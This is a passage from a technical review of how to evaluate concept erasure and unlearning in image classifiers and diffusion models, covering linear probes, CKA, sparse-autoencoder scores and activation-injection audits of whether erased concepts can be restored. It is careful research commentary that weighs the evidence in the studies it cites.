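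The untrained denoiser is only a stand-in for the baseline in the definition of removal, which is a model never trained on churches. That model would still have learned about walls, towers and roofs, so a probe on its activations might separate "church" from "barn" quite well. If its probe accuracy were 78%, the erased model would be only 3 points above it, and $S$ would fall to 17%. With 200 test prompts, a 3-point difference is well within the noise.

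## What classifiers find after unlearning, and in models that never saw the concept

Most of the evidence on this comes from image classifiers. Retraining a small classifier without one class takes little compute, so researchers can build a model that was never trained on that class. Such a model usually doesn't exist for large generators. For classifiers, unlearning means making a network that sorts pictures into, say, ten classes stop recognising one of them while staying accurate on the rest.

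The reasoning about baselines also applies to generators, but the numbers measured on classifiers do not. A classifier ends in a layer with one row of weights per class, and an edit can stop the model from predicting a class by changing little more than that row. A denoiser has no such row, and its nearest equivalent is the cross-attention matrices that UCE and ESD-x edit. The baseline may also be higher for a generator, because a denoiser that never trained on churches would still receive the text encoder's distinct vector for "church".

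### Recognising a class that the network never trained on

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, trained ResNets, a standard type of image network, on three sets of small labelled images: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). They made each network forget one or more classes. For comparison, they used the same settings to train new networks from scratch on only the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, they repeated the one-class experiment for all ten classes and averaged the results.

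They compared seven ways of forgetting:

- Random-label fine-tunes the network on pictures of the forgotten class with random other labels.
- SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for that class.
- NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forgotten pictures while lowering it on the rest.
- SCRUB trains a copy to agree with the original network on the remaining classes and disagree on the forgotten one.
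- UNSIR trains on noise designed to maximise the error for the forgotten class, then repairs the network with other pictures.
- SVD needs no training and suppresses directions in the activations that are specific to the forgotten class.
- Plain fine-tuning continues training on the remaining classes and relies on the network to forget the missing one.

Output accuracy is the share of test pictures of the forgotten class that the network itself labels correctly. For the linear probe, Gao and colleagues froze the network and trained a new final layer on labelled pictures of all classes, including the forgotten one. They also ran a nearest-class-mean probe. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies on the forgotten class.

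| Network | Output | Linear probe | Nearest class mean | Probe, points above retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | +16.7 |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% | 47.1% | 0 |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 93.7% | +15.2 |
| Random-label | 0% | 92.5% | 80.3% | +15.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.7% | 89.7% | 89.6% | +12.4 |
| UNSIR | 0.5% | 85.3% | 62.7% | +7.9 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 55.3% | −2.6 |
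| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 52.0% | −10.3 |
| SVD | 0% | 61.8% | 34.5% | −15.6 |

Every method except plain fine-tuning succeeds when judged by output accuracy. But after Random-label or SalUn, a probe that replaces the network's final layer with a new one recognises the forgotten class almost as well as the original network did. The probe also reaches 77.4% on a network that never trained on the class, so high probe accuracy alone doesn't show that the class survived unlearning.

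This happens because the probe learns the missing class from its own labelled training pictures. If the class is airplanes, for example, the frozen network only has to provide activations in which airplanes differ from other things. A network that can tell birds, ships and trucks apart probably already responds to wings, sky and metal. Gao and colleagues attribute the result to the transferability of learned features, which researchers normally consider a strength of deep networks.

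High probe accuracy therefore does not prove that an edited model has retained a concept. The relevant measure is how far its accuracy exceeds the never-trained model's. Training on the class raised probe accuracy by 16.7 points, and about 15 of those points remain after Random-label and SalUn. The correction matters more for UNSIR, where probe accuracy is 91% of the original model's but only 48% of the gain from training on the class remains. After SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD, accuracy is below the never-trained model's, so the linear probe provides no evidence that those edited models retained the class.

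On CIFAR-100 with one class forgotten, the probe reaches 85.2% on the retrained baseline network and 75.0% on the original, so the 79.0% after Random-label is not evidence of retention. Part of the gap between the baseline and the original may be noise, because the averages cover only five forgotten classes with 100 test pictures each. The score also counts only pictures of the forgotten class, so a probe can raise it by assigning that label too often. On the retrained network, accuracy on the other 99 classes falls from 76.0% with its own final layer to 74.1% with the probe, which fits this explanation. An audit should therefore also measure how often the probe detects the concept when it is absent.

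The baseline seems to depend on what else the network has learned. When Gao and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-100 classes in two families of related classes, the probe reached 75.9% on the original network and 60.9% on the retrained one. With 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes removed, the figures were 66.1% and 30.4%. A concept probably has a high baseline if closely related concepts remain in the training data.

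### A mismatch between the features and the final layer

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between output and probe to a mismatch between the network's final layer and its features, the activations just before that layer. For an activation $h$, the network gives class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot h$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Late in training, classifiers tend towards neural collapse, in which the activations of each class gather around their mean $\mu_k$, the means lie as far apart as possible, and each $w_k$ points in the direction of $\mu_k$. An edit can then hide class $k$ by turning $w_k$ away from $\mu_k$, without moving any activations.

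They prove that this is what the NegGrad objective leads to if the means cannot move. With the means centred on zero, forgetting class $k$ gives

$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad w_i \propto \alpha\,\mu_i + \beta\,\mu_k \quad (i \neq k)$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1. The row for the forgotten class now points directly away from that class's pictures. Every other row makes a smaller angle with them, so if the network picks the class by direction, some other class always wins.

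The proof assumes that the features stay fixed, so experiments are needed to test whether real methods leave them fixed. When Random-label updated only the final layer, output accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to 0%, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, compared with 92.9% when it updated the whole network. The features in the final-layer case are identical to the original model's, so a probe would be exactly as accurate as before. When Random-label updated the whole network, output accuracy collapsed within the first few iterations while probe accuracy hardly moved. The explanation fits NegGrad+ and SVD less well, since their much lower probe accuracies mean that the features changed.

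Gao and colleagues propose a remedy that ties each class's weights to the class's current mean activation, so that an edit can no longer move the final layer out of alignment with the features. Combined with UNSIR, it cut probe accuracy on the forgotten class to 31.2%, while the probe still classified 91.6% of the other pictures correctly. They write that the remedy consistently brings probe accuracy below that of the retrained network, but in their CIFAR-10 results it stays above that level for Random-label (85.7%) and SalUn (84.7%). The networks from those two methods also still label roughly 80% of the forgotten pictures correctly.

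After UNSIR, the network scores 46 points below one that was never trained on the class. By the probe this counts as removal, but the network's features are far less suited to the class than those of the never-trained network, and an unusually low score could itself reveal which class was erased.

### Low accuracy can also mean damage

A probe also fails if the edit has ruined the features in general. Probing for other concepts checks for this. NegGrad+ and SVD pass this check in Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, with probe accuracies of 92.1% and 90.4% on the remaining classes, against 90.5% for the retrained network.

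In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) report a case that fails the check. They made a ResNet-18 forget the airplanes in CIFAR-10 and compared it with ten networks retrained from different random seeds. They tested methods including SCRUB, UNSIR, SSD, Amnesiac and POUR-P, which edits the features directly.

| Network | Probe, airplanes | Probe, other classes | CKA with retrained networks, airplanes |
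|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.1% | 0.580 |
| Retrained without airplanes | 45.1% | 98.3% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 98.1% | 0.517 |
| UNSIR | 54.2% | 23.9% | 0.017 |
| SSD | 70.2% | 97.4% | 0.603 |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 97.5% | 0.087 |
| POUR-P | 83.4% | 98.1% | 0.627 |

UNSIR comes close to the baseline on airplanes only because little of the network still works. When Gao and colleagues used the same method, it left the other classes largely intact, so the damage here is probably due to the settings rather than the method.

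The retrained baseline here is 45.1%, whereas Gao and colleagues found 77.4% with the same architecture and dataset. Yong and colleagues tested airplanes instead of averaging over ten classes, trained the probe for only ten passes at a low learning rate, and started from weights already trained on CIFAR-100, any of which could contribute to the difference. A baseline from one paper therefore can't be used in another, and the same probe, trained in the same way, has to be run on both the unlearned and the retrained model.

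The last column of the table shows centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares how two networks arrange the same pictures. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the two networks' activations for picture $i$, after subtracting each network's mean activation. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (x_i \cdot x_j)(y_i \cdot y_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (x_i \cdot x_j)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (y_i \cdot y_j)^2}}$$

The product $x_i \cdot x_j$ measures how similar pictures $i$ and $j$ are inside the first network, and $y_i \cdot y_j$ does the same for the second. The numerator multiplies these two similarities for every pair of pictures and adds up the results. CKA is 1 if the two networks arrange the pictures in the same way up to rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 if the arrangements have almost nothing in common. It doesn't require individual neurons to correspond, so it can compare networks trained from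 different seeds, which rarely match neuron by neuron.

On airplane pictures, retrained networks have an average CKA of 0.800 with each other, and the original network has 0.580 with them. SCRUB looked nearly perfect under the probe, but its CKA is 0.517, so it resembles a retrained network less than the original did. Amnesiac has a CKA of 0.087, although a probe still finds most of the airplanes. A low CKA shows that a network's features differ from a retrained network's, but it doesn't show that the concept survived.

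Yong and colleagues also checked how much retrained networks differ from one another. Pairs had CKA values between about 0.777 and 0.836 on airplanes. In 10,000 random resamplings of the retrained networks, all seven unlearning methods fell outside the range every time, while an extra retrained network did so in 0.09% of cases. Few erasure studies include a control this good, which requires many retrained models.

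To locate the differences, they first compared the direction in which the mean airplane activation shifts. SCRUB's shift has a cosine of 0.925 with the shift from retraining, against 0.956 for the extra retrained network. On pictures of the other classes, SCRUB's cosine is −0.280 and the extra retrained network's is 0.543, so SCRUB moves those features partly in the opposite direction from retraining.

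Next they split every airplane activation into a part along the retraining direction and a part perpendicular to it, and computed CKA for each. As controls they used 100 random directions and 45 directions between pairs of retrained networks. POUR-P's similarity to retrained networks was unusually low along the retraining direction and unusually high in the perpendicular part. The original network showed the same pattern. So the remaining difference between POUR-P and retrained networks lies mostly along the retraining direction. The evidence for this pattern is weaker for SCRUB and SSD, and UNSIR and Amnesiac differ from retrained networks in all directions.

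These measures do not reliably predict how easily the class returns. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on five airplane pictures until they recognised 90% of airplanes in the test set. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached that level, after 44 to 48 passes, and SSD needed 25 to 35. Amnesiac never reached it in three runs, despite its high probe accuracy. SCRUB took only four or five passes, but its accuracy on all other classes had dropped to 0% by then, so it may have been labelling everything an airplane.

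### Similarity to the original or to a retrained network

In a larger-scale study, *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) made a ResNet-50 forget 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. After every method they tried, its features were more similar to the original network's than to the retrained network's. They also found that methods could achieve much of their apparent success by changing only the final layer, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' account.

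The comparison with the original is weaker evidence than it looks. An edited network starts from the original's weights, while the retrained one starts from random weights, so even a perfect edit might stay closer to the original. The CKA scores also fall in a narrow range. One of the best methods, pseudo-labelling, reassigns each forgotten picture to the most likely remaining class. On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, its CKA with the retrained network was 0.916, compared with 0.898 for the unedited original. Kim and colleagues used only one retrained network, so it is unclear whether a second one would have scored much higher than 0.916 against the first.

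They tried to widen the scale by choosing forgotten classes that resemble the test images. This lowered the similarity between the original and retrained networks, because the retrained network had fewer related classes from which to learn the same features. As the number of forgotten classes rose from 100 to 300, pseudo-labelling continued to do well on outputs, but its features matched the retrained network's less and less.

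Other methods badly damaged the features. On Office-Home, networks unlearned with gradient ascent (which raises the loss on the forgotten pictures), random labelling or SalUn had a CKA below 0.10 with the retrained network. A classifier that labels each picture by its nearest neighbours in feature space reached 30% to 44% accuracy with these networks, compared with 77% for the retrained one. SalUn had not caused such damage on CIFAR-10.

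When no retrained model exists, Kim and colleagues suggest using similarity to the original model instead, with lower similarity indicating more forgetting. By that measure, the three ruined networks would rank as having forgotten the most. The measure therefore needs at least a separate test of whether the features still work for other concepts.

### Internal scores for erased diffusion models

Kim and colleagues say that their benchmark does not apply directly to generators. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores that do, without requiring a retrained model. Both compare the original and erased models using the features of a sparse autoencoder attached to a cross-attention block.

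The Feature Overlap (FO) score uses the $K$ most active features, with $K = 20$ in their experiments. Let $r_c$ be the share of these features that stay the same after erasure on prompts with the concept, and $r_{\neg c}$ the share that stay the same on other prompts. The score is

$$\text{FO} = \frac{(1 - r_c) + r_{\neg c}}{2}$$

The Feature Activation Correlation (FAC) score has the same form but replaces the two shares with cosine similarities between average feature activations before and after erasure. A high score means that activations changed for the concept and stayed the same for everything else.

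An edit gets an FO score of 0.5 if it changes nothing ($r_c = r_{\neg c} = 1$) or if it replaces all the top features on every prompt ($r_c = r_{\neg c} = 0$). Xiahou and colleagues read UCE's scores near 0.5 as a sign that it changed little, and ConceptPrune's as a sign that it disturbed unrelated features. The two shares support such readings but the combined score does not, so it would be better to report the shares separately.

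They tested SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that generates an image in one to four steps, on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. ConceptPrune deletes neurons linked to the concept. Their own method, ConceptACP, uses the autoencoder to suppress the concept's features in one block's output, then trains the block to produce that output without the autoencoder. The table shows averages over the four concepts, and its output measurements use four-step images.

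| Method | FO | FAC | Images without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.76 | 0.73 | 28.2% |
| UCE | 0.57 | 0.53 | 31.7% |
| ConceptPrune | 0.58 | 0.60 | 45.0% |
| ConceptACP | 0.90 | 0.96 | 69.1% |

ESD ranks second on both internal scores but last on the images. Its scores for churches are 0.75 and 0.60, yet a classifier still found churches in 96.4% of the images. The most active features can therefore change considerably while the model continues to draw the concept. ConceptACP leads partly because it changes the kind of features that the scores measure, and Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may favour methods based on sparse autoencoders. Because the scores use only the original model as a reference, they measure selective change, and no value on them shows that the concept is absent.

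### Concepts that share features with their neighbours

An edit scores well on FO and FAC if it changes one concept and leaves the rest alone. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that some concepts overlap too much with their neighbours for any edit to do both. They describe a concept by the region its prompts occupy in a denoiser's cross-attention activations. The entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the fraction of that region that other concepts also occupy. They estimate $\kappa$ in Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

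Suppose an erased model draws a horse with probability at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the prompt. For a prompt that used to produce a horse every time, the probability has dropped by at least $1-\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues assume that the probability changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement in the activation, so the activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Since other concepts share a fraction $\kappa$ of the region, their activations have to move as well, by an average of

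$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

The last step is the most delicate because it needs a further regularity assumption to get from $\kappa$ to $\gamma$. The coefficient $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region, whereas $\gamma$ is an average over prompts for all other concepts, many of which have little to do with horses. The constant $L$ also has to account for the rest of the network, since an edit to later layers could stop the model from generating horses without changing the measured activation.

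The experiments show the predicted conflict. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. No method both removed the target from more than 90% of the images whose prompts named it and kept more than 80% of the original model's success with neighbouring concepts. STEREO, a method trained to withstand adversarial prompts, removed the target from 99.8% of such images but kept only 18.0% of that success. UCE removed it from 80.6% and kept 88.6% of the success. STEREO did more damage when the target was more entangled with its neighbours, keeping 32.0% of the success for the neighbours of castles and 1.8% for those of dogs.

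The evidence for a precise relationship with $\kappa$ is weaker. With five more targets and four methods, average success with neighbours fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as $\kappa$ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The $\kappa$ estimate for castles jumps to 0.77 when Wang and colleagues measure it at step 10 of 50 instead of step 25, although the ranking of concepts stays mostly the same. On FLUX, their estimator could not separate unrelated concepts.

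The bound also sets a minimum for how much the neighbours' activations must change, but that doesn't mean their images must get worse. A generator retrained without horses would have very different activations for donkeys but might still draw them well. Gao and colleagues' retrained CIFAR-10 networks were slightly more accurate on the remaining classes than the original (94.7% against 94.0%). The harm Wang and colleagues observed may therefore come from editing a trained model rather than from the concept's absence.

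The probe's accuracy on a model never trained on the concept is therefore a better target for an edit than chance accuracy. A model trained on donkeys but never on horses would still have features for hooves, manes and four-legged bodies, and a probe could use them to recognise horses. An edit that destroys those features to make the probe fail does more than is needed to remove horses, and is likely to make the model worse at generating donkeys.

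## Restoring the concept while the weights stay fixed

A probe may find information that the erased model can no longer use. To test whether the model can still use it, an experimenter keeps the weights fixed, changes an activation, the starting noise or the prompt's vectors, and counts how often churches return. If the new input already describes a church, the church in the image may come from the input instead of the model.

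SAE-Audit, by Shi and colleagues, is the most detailed test of this kind. It turns a concept into a fixed vector, adds the vector to the erased model's activations during generation, and measures how often the concept reappears. Its matched prompts and layer rankings are equally useful for training probes.

### Building the vector

Each audit covers one concept and one erasure method, such as cats and UCE. For every concept, Shi and colleagues wrote 20 matched prompt pairs in five families of scenes and ran each pair with ten seeds. They used three families to build the vector, one to tune its strength and one for the final test. All three stages used the same seeds, so the final test had new scenes but the same starting noise. They excluded about a fifth of the candidates because the erased model still drew the concept. Of 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough candidates left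 to audit.

Shi and colleagues then ranked 38 blocks of the denoiser by their response to the concept in the original model, once by the consistency of the response and once by its relative size. They kept the top three blocks from each ranking and ran a complete audit for each set.

At each chosen block they trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations only. With $m$ and $s$ as the mean and standard deviation of each channel, it rescales an activation $h$ to $\tilde h = (h - m)/s$ and computes

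$$z = \text{TopK}\left(\text{ReLU}\left(W_e(\tilde h - b_d) + b_e\right)\right), \qquad \tilde h \approx W_d z + b_d$$

$z$ has four times as many features as the block has channels, and only its 32 largest entries stay active. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that one feature adds to the activation. Training doesn't use the erased model, so the edit can't influence the features, and the same feature can be used to compare both models.

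The next step picks features that respond to the concept and that the edit has weakened. Let $d_i$ be the average activation of feature $i$ with the concept minus its average without it, and let $\bar d_i^{\,\text{orig}}$ and $\bar d_i^{\,\text{er}}$ be the means of this difference in the original and erased models. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the scores are

$$A_i = \frac{|\bar d_i^{\,\text{orig}}|}{\text{Std}[d_i^{\,\text{orig}}]}, \qquad R_i = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\bar d_i^{\,\text{er}}}{\bar d_i^{\,\text{orig}}},\, 0,\, 1\right), \qquad V_i = A_i\,(1 - R_i)$$

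$A_i$ is high if the feature responds to the concept strongly and reliably. $R_i$ is the share of that response left after erasure. Suppose a feature responds to cats with a mean difference of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so $A_i = 4$. If the difference falls to 0.4 after erasure, $V_i$ is 3.2. If it falls only to 1.8, $V_i$ is 0.4. Shi and colleagues took the ten features with the highest $V_i$ at each block, 30 in all, and set the entries of the vector $\pi$ to $\bar d_i^{\,\text{orig}}$ for these features and to zero for the rest.

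### Adding it during generation

At each of the 50 sampling steps and at every image position, the audit encodes the erased model's activation, adds $\alpha\pi$ to the features, decodes the result and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Since the decoder is linear apart from a constant, most of this cancels:

$$W_d\left(z + \alpha\pi\right) + b_d + \left[\tilde h - W_d z - b_d\right] = \tilde h + \alpha W_d \pi$$

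In the block's original units, the whole intervention is therefore

$$h' = h + \alpha\, s \odot (W_d \pi)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. This is activation injection in its simplest form, the same shift for every prompt, seed and position. The autoencoder only supplies the direction, which may be why recovery did not change in a check where Shi and colleagues made its reconstructions much worse.

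They inject only in the branch of the denoiser that receives the prompt, where classifier-free guidance amplifies the effect of even a modest shift.

The random control vector uses the real vector's values, shuffled and assigned to an equal number of other features. A concept counts as recovered if its detector scores are significantly higher with the real vector than with the random one and the share of images above a strict cutoff is at least 20 percentage points higher. Both vectors use the strength $\alpha$ that worked best for the real vector on the tuning scenes, which slightly favours the real one.

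### Which concepts came back

The table gives the share of test images in which the detector found the concept, for eight of the thirteen concepts and four of the six methods. Each figure comes from whichever layer ranking gave the better result. With the random vector, the detector found the concept in at most 6% of images for every combination shown.

| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
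|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 74% | 10% | 76% | 62% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 69% | 18% | 92% | 56% |
| Nudity | 91% | 71% | 48% | 59% | 77% |
| Van Gogh | 68% | 12% | 0% | 15% | not audited |
| Monet | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seurat | 84% | 94% | 55% | 78% | 91% |
| Spider-Man | 100% | 24% | 4% | 55% | 3% |

Of the 67 combinations, 22 met the criterion under the consistency ranking, 37 under the relative-size ranking, and 40 under at least one. Those 40 include 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted content. All five recovered style combinations are for Seurat. A check on two of them found that the result was sensitive to whether "pointillism" was among the detector's labels, so the vector may have restored dots of paint more than Seurat's particular style.

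Each combination has two chances to succeed, because a success under either ranking counts. Shi and colleagues also reused test scenes and let test results influence some design choices, so they call these results exploratory.

The detector can also count fragments of an object as the object. Bicycles score 100% with all four methods in the table, but repeated bicycle frames fill the injected images and crowd out the person described in the prompt. Other outputs had cat fur but no cat. To catch such cases, Shi and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to compare each injected image with the erased model's image for the same prompt and seed. Of the 40 recovered combinations, 31 also kept enough of the scene.

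A test on new scenes, with the vector fixed in advance, gave a much weaker result. For cats after UCE, the detector found the concept in 7 of 48 images with the real vector and 0 of 48 with the random one. If the images were independent, chance would rarely produce such a gap, but 15% is far below the earlier 76%, and the gap falls short of the 20-point margin. In a small pilot on FLUX, with English springer spaniels and Zhang and colleagues' double-projection method, the dog was detected in 11 of 48 images with the real vector and 8 of 48 with the random one, which is no evidence of recovery.

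The human ratings are more favourable. Three raters judged a sample of images generated after UCE had erased cats. In 10 of 20 injected images, the cat was recognisable and the scene matched the prompt on both points they checked, compared with 1 of 20 random-control images. The injection can therefore bring back recognisable cats, but 20 images are too few to estimate reliably how often it does.

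### A direction that reads well can steer badly

The weight vector $w$ of a linear probe is a natural vector to inject because it points from "no cat" towards "cat". Shi and colleagues tried it and several other vectors, all scaled to move the activations equally far. The table shows each vector's average success at the blocks from the relative-size ranking. In the last column, "recovered" requires only the 20-point margin over random vectors, not a significance test, so the audit's vector reaches 38 instead of 37.

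| Injected direction | All | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted | Nudity | Recovered, of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened features (SAE-Audit) | 40% | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% | 38 |
| Features chosen by SAeUron's score | 35% | 62% | 22% | 20% | 21% | 33 |
| Features with the largest response | 22% | 57% | 8% | 0% | 5% | 20 |
| Difference of means | 20% | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% | 23 |
| Linear probe | 5% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 6% | 4 |
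| Another concept's features | 4% | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% | 5 |
| Random features | 2% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% | n/a |

The linear probe's direction does hardly better than another concept's features. A likely reason lies in what a classifier optimises. If activations with and without cats have means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and their distributions are Gaussian, the best linear classifier has the direction

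$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks directions in which activations vary a lot and magnifies those in which they barely vary. A tiny but reliable difference separates two classes very well, even if later layers don't use it. The plain difference of means, which lacks this factor, works better. So an erased model may not respond to a probe's direction even though it can still draw the concept.

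The difference of means worked best for styles. It restored the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, where the sparse vectors mostly failed. This weakens any claim that the edits erased styles more deeply than objects. A painter's style may involve small changes to many features, which a vector built from only 30 features would miss. The detector also found Monet's style in only 47% of the original model's images, so there was less to recover.

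The features that the edit weakened most are not necessarily the best ones to restore. SAeUron, an erasure method that suppresses features of a sparse autoencoder, has its own score for choosing them. In a separate comparison on cats after erasure with UCE that varied only the choice of features, restoring the features chosen by SAeUron's score brought back 21 cats in 48 images, compared with 8 for the most weakened features.

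### How much of the cat was in the vector

The values in $\pi$ come from the original model, which can draw cats. Shi and colleagues stress that their audit therefore measures how the erased model responds to a supplied direction and doesn't establish how much of the concept the model retained. In one control, the injected vector could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The vector may strengthen a signal of the model's own that the edit weakened, it may bypass the edited layers, or it may supply the content from which the model assembles the cat.

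The location of the edit affects which of these explanations is plausible. Five of the six methods change only cross-attention weights. If an experimenter replaced the output of every edited layer with that layer's output in the original model, the images would be identical to the original's, however drastic the edit. Injection is a crude version of this replacement. Recovery after UCE or MACE therefore confirms that the other layers can still build a cat from a suitable signal, which is expected because their weights have not changed.

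ESD-u is a harder test because it edits those other layers. Cats and fire hydrants mostly stayed absent, but bicycles, trucks, Seurat's style, Stormtroopers and nudity met the criterion for recovery. The edited layers can evidently still respond to those vectors, at least well enough for the detector to identify the concept.

Controls that use random vectors or vectors for other concepts show that the direction matters, but they do not show where the knowledge is. The ideal control would inject the cat vector into a model never trained on cats. Even if such a model exists, a failure would be hard to interpret, because two separately trained networks rarely use the same directions for the same concepts, and the vector could fail for that reason alone. A more practical control would take the vector's values from the erased model. If amplifying that model's own weakened response to "cat" brought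 the animal back, the values at least would not have come from the original model. One of Shi and colleagues' controls partly does this. It uses features whose response survived the edit, but it still fills in the original model's values, and it was rarely more effective than using the weakened features.

### Restoration in a classifier retrained without the class

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on image classifiers in *Suppression or Deletion*, and included a retrained model. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 or on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then applied 12 methods for making the model forget one class, birds in CIFAR-10 and gas pumps in ImageNette.

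They used a sparse autoencoder to find "expert" features, which are active on most pictures of the class and on few others. Switching these off in the original network lowered accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point. To test an unlearned network, they ran both networks on the same picture and moved each expert feature towards its value in the original:

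$$\hat h_j = h_j^{\text{unl}} + \alpha\left(h_j^{\text{orig}} - h_j^{\text{unl}}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the feature would equal the original's value. Jang and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$, which overshoots it by nine times the difference.

Most unlearned networks recognised the class again. SCRUB's accuracy on birds rose from 6% to 100% at each of the three layers tested. But a network that started from the pretrained checkpoint and trained only on the remaining classes also recognised the class again. Depending on the layer, its accuracy rose from 0% to between 96% and nearly 100% on birds, and from 0% to 43%, 85% or 99% on gas pumps.

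Jang and colleagues conclude that features from pretraining survive in the retrained network. This is plausible because ImageNet-21K contains many birds, and the retrained network is therefore not a never-trained model. Restoration could still be high in a network without those features, because the injected values come from the original network's response to the same picture, and the original has already recognised the bird.

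It is also odd that the retrained network gives the right label so often, because its training never linked the label "bird" to a picture. Training on the other nine classes teaches the final layer to give "bird" a low score on their pictures. An activation pushed ten times too far may resemble none of those classes, and "bird" could then score highest only because the other nine labels score low. Injecting random features, or features of a different missing class, at the same strength would test this explanation, but Jang and colleagues report neither control.

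Low restoration is hard to interpret too. EU-K, a method that resets layers of the network, stayed at 0% throughout. Jang and colleagues count this as deletion, but the new layers may just not respond to the old features. With CF-K, another method they consider relatively effective, injecting bird features at one layer lowered accuracy on birds from 12.2% to 0.1%. If the edit had deleted the features, injecting them should have had no effect, so the injection probably disrupted the network.

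### Partial images, extra noise and classifier guidance

Lu and colleagues tried several ways to restore ten objects and three painters' styles erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested ESD, UCE, STEREO and gradient ascent, along with two other erasure methods, the task-vector method and RECE. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. RECE repeatedly finds embeddings that bring the concept back and uses a formula to remove their effect. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on other concepts, as a check for general damage.

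| Method | Plain prompt | Extra noise | Original draws first 5 of 50 steps | First 10 of 50 steps | Learned embedding | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
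| STEREO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

When the original model starts the picture, it provides a rough layout and perhaps the outline of a church, and the erased model then continues with the usual prompt. Success rises with the number of steps the original model runs. For UCE, the success rate is 4.4% with none, 42.7% with five and 62.1% with ten, compared with 78.0% for an unedited model. The gradient ascent results show that a model can fail to complete the concept from a partial image even when it still draws other things about half the time. But gradient ascent trains the model to avoid churches, and a model that had never been trained on them might complete the outline more often. To measure how much the partial image contributes, an experimenter could have the unedited model finish it with an empty prompt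 or a prompt for something else.

In the inpainting test, Lu and colleagues covered the centre of a picture of the concept with a white square and had each model fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, even for the methods that resisted every other test. But the square covers only 19% of the picture and the classifier is given the whole picture, so much of the recognition may come from the 81% that was left visible. Classifying the picture with the white square still in place would give the baseline. CLIP scores for the filled square alone are more informative. They were 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for the task vector and 22.7 for STEREO. The task-vector model filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, though the surrounding swirls already indicate what belongs there.

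Adding extra random noise after each denoising step supplies no information about the concept. The sampler wanders further from its usual path and may come across a church that the prompt no longer leads to. The choice of image does bring in outside knowledge, because Lu and colleagues generated 24 versions per prompt and let CLIP select the one closest to the concept. If a model draws a church in 1% of images, 24 independent tries will produce at least one with probability

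$$1 - 0.99^{24} \approx 21\%$$

ESD-u's rate rose from 1.0% with plain prompts to 27.7% in this test, but selecting among 24 tries with CLIP could alone account for most of that gain. When Shi and colleagues gave the noise test only one try per prompt, it succeeded 4% of the time on average. A proper control would give the ordinary sampler 24 tries too, with the same CLIP selection.

The published version of the study adds Lu and colleagues' test with latent classifier guidance. They train a small classifier $f$ to recognise the concept in noisy latents, and at each step they nudge the latent in the direction that raises its confidence. As Lu and colleagues describe the update, its size depends on a guidance strength $g$ and the current noise level $\sigma_t$, so it has the form

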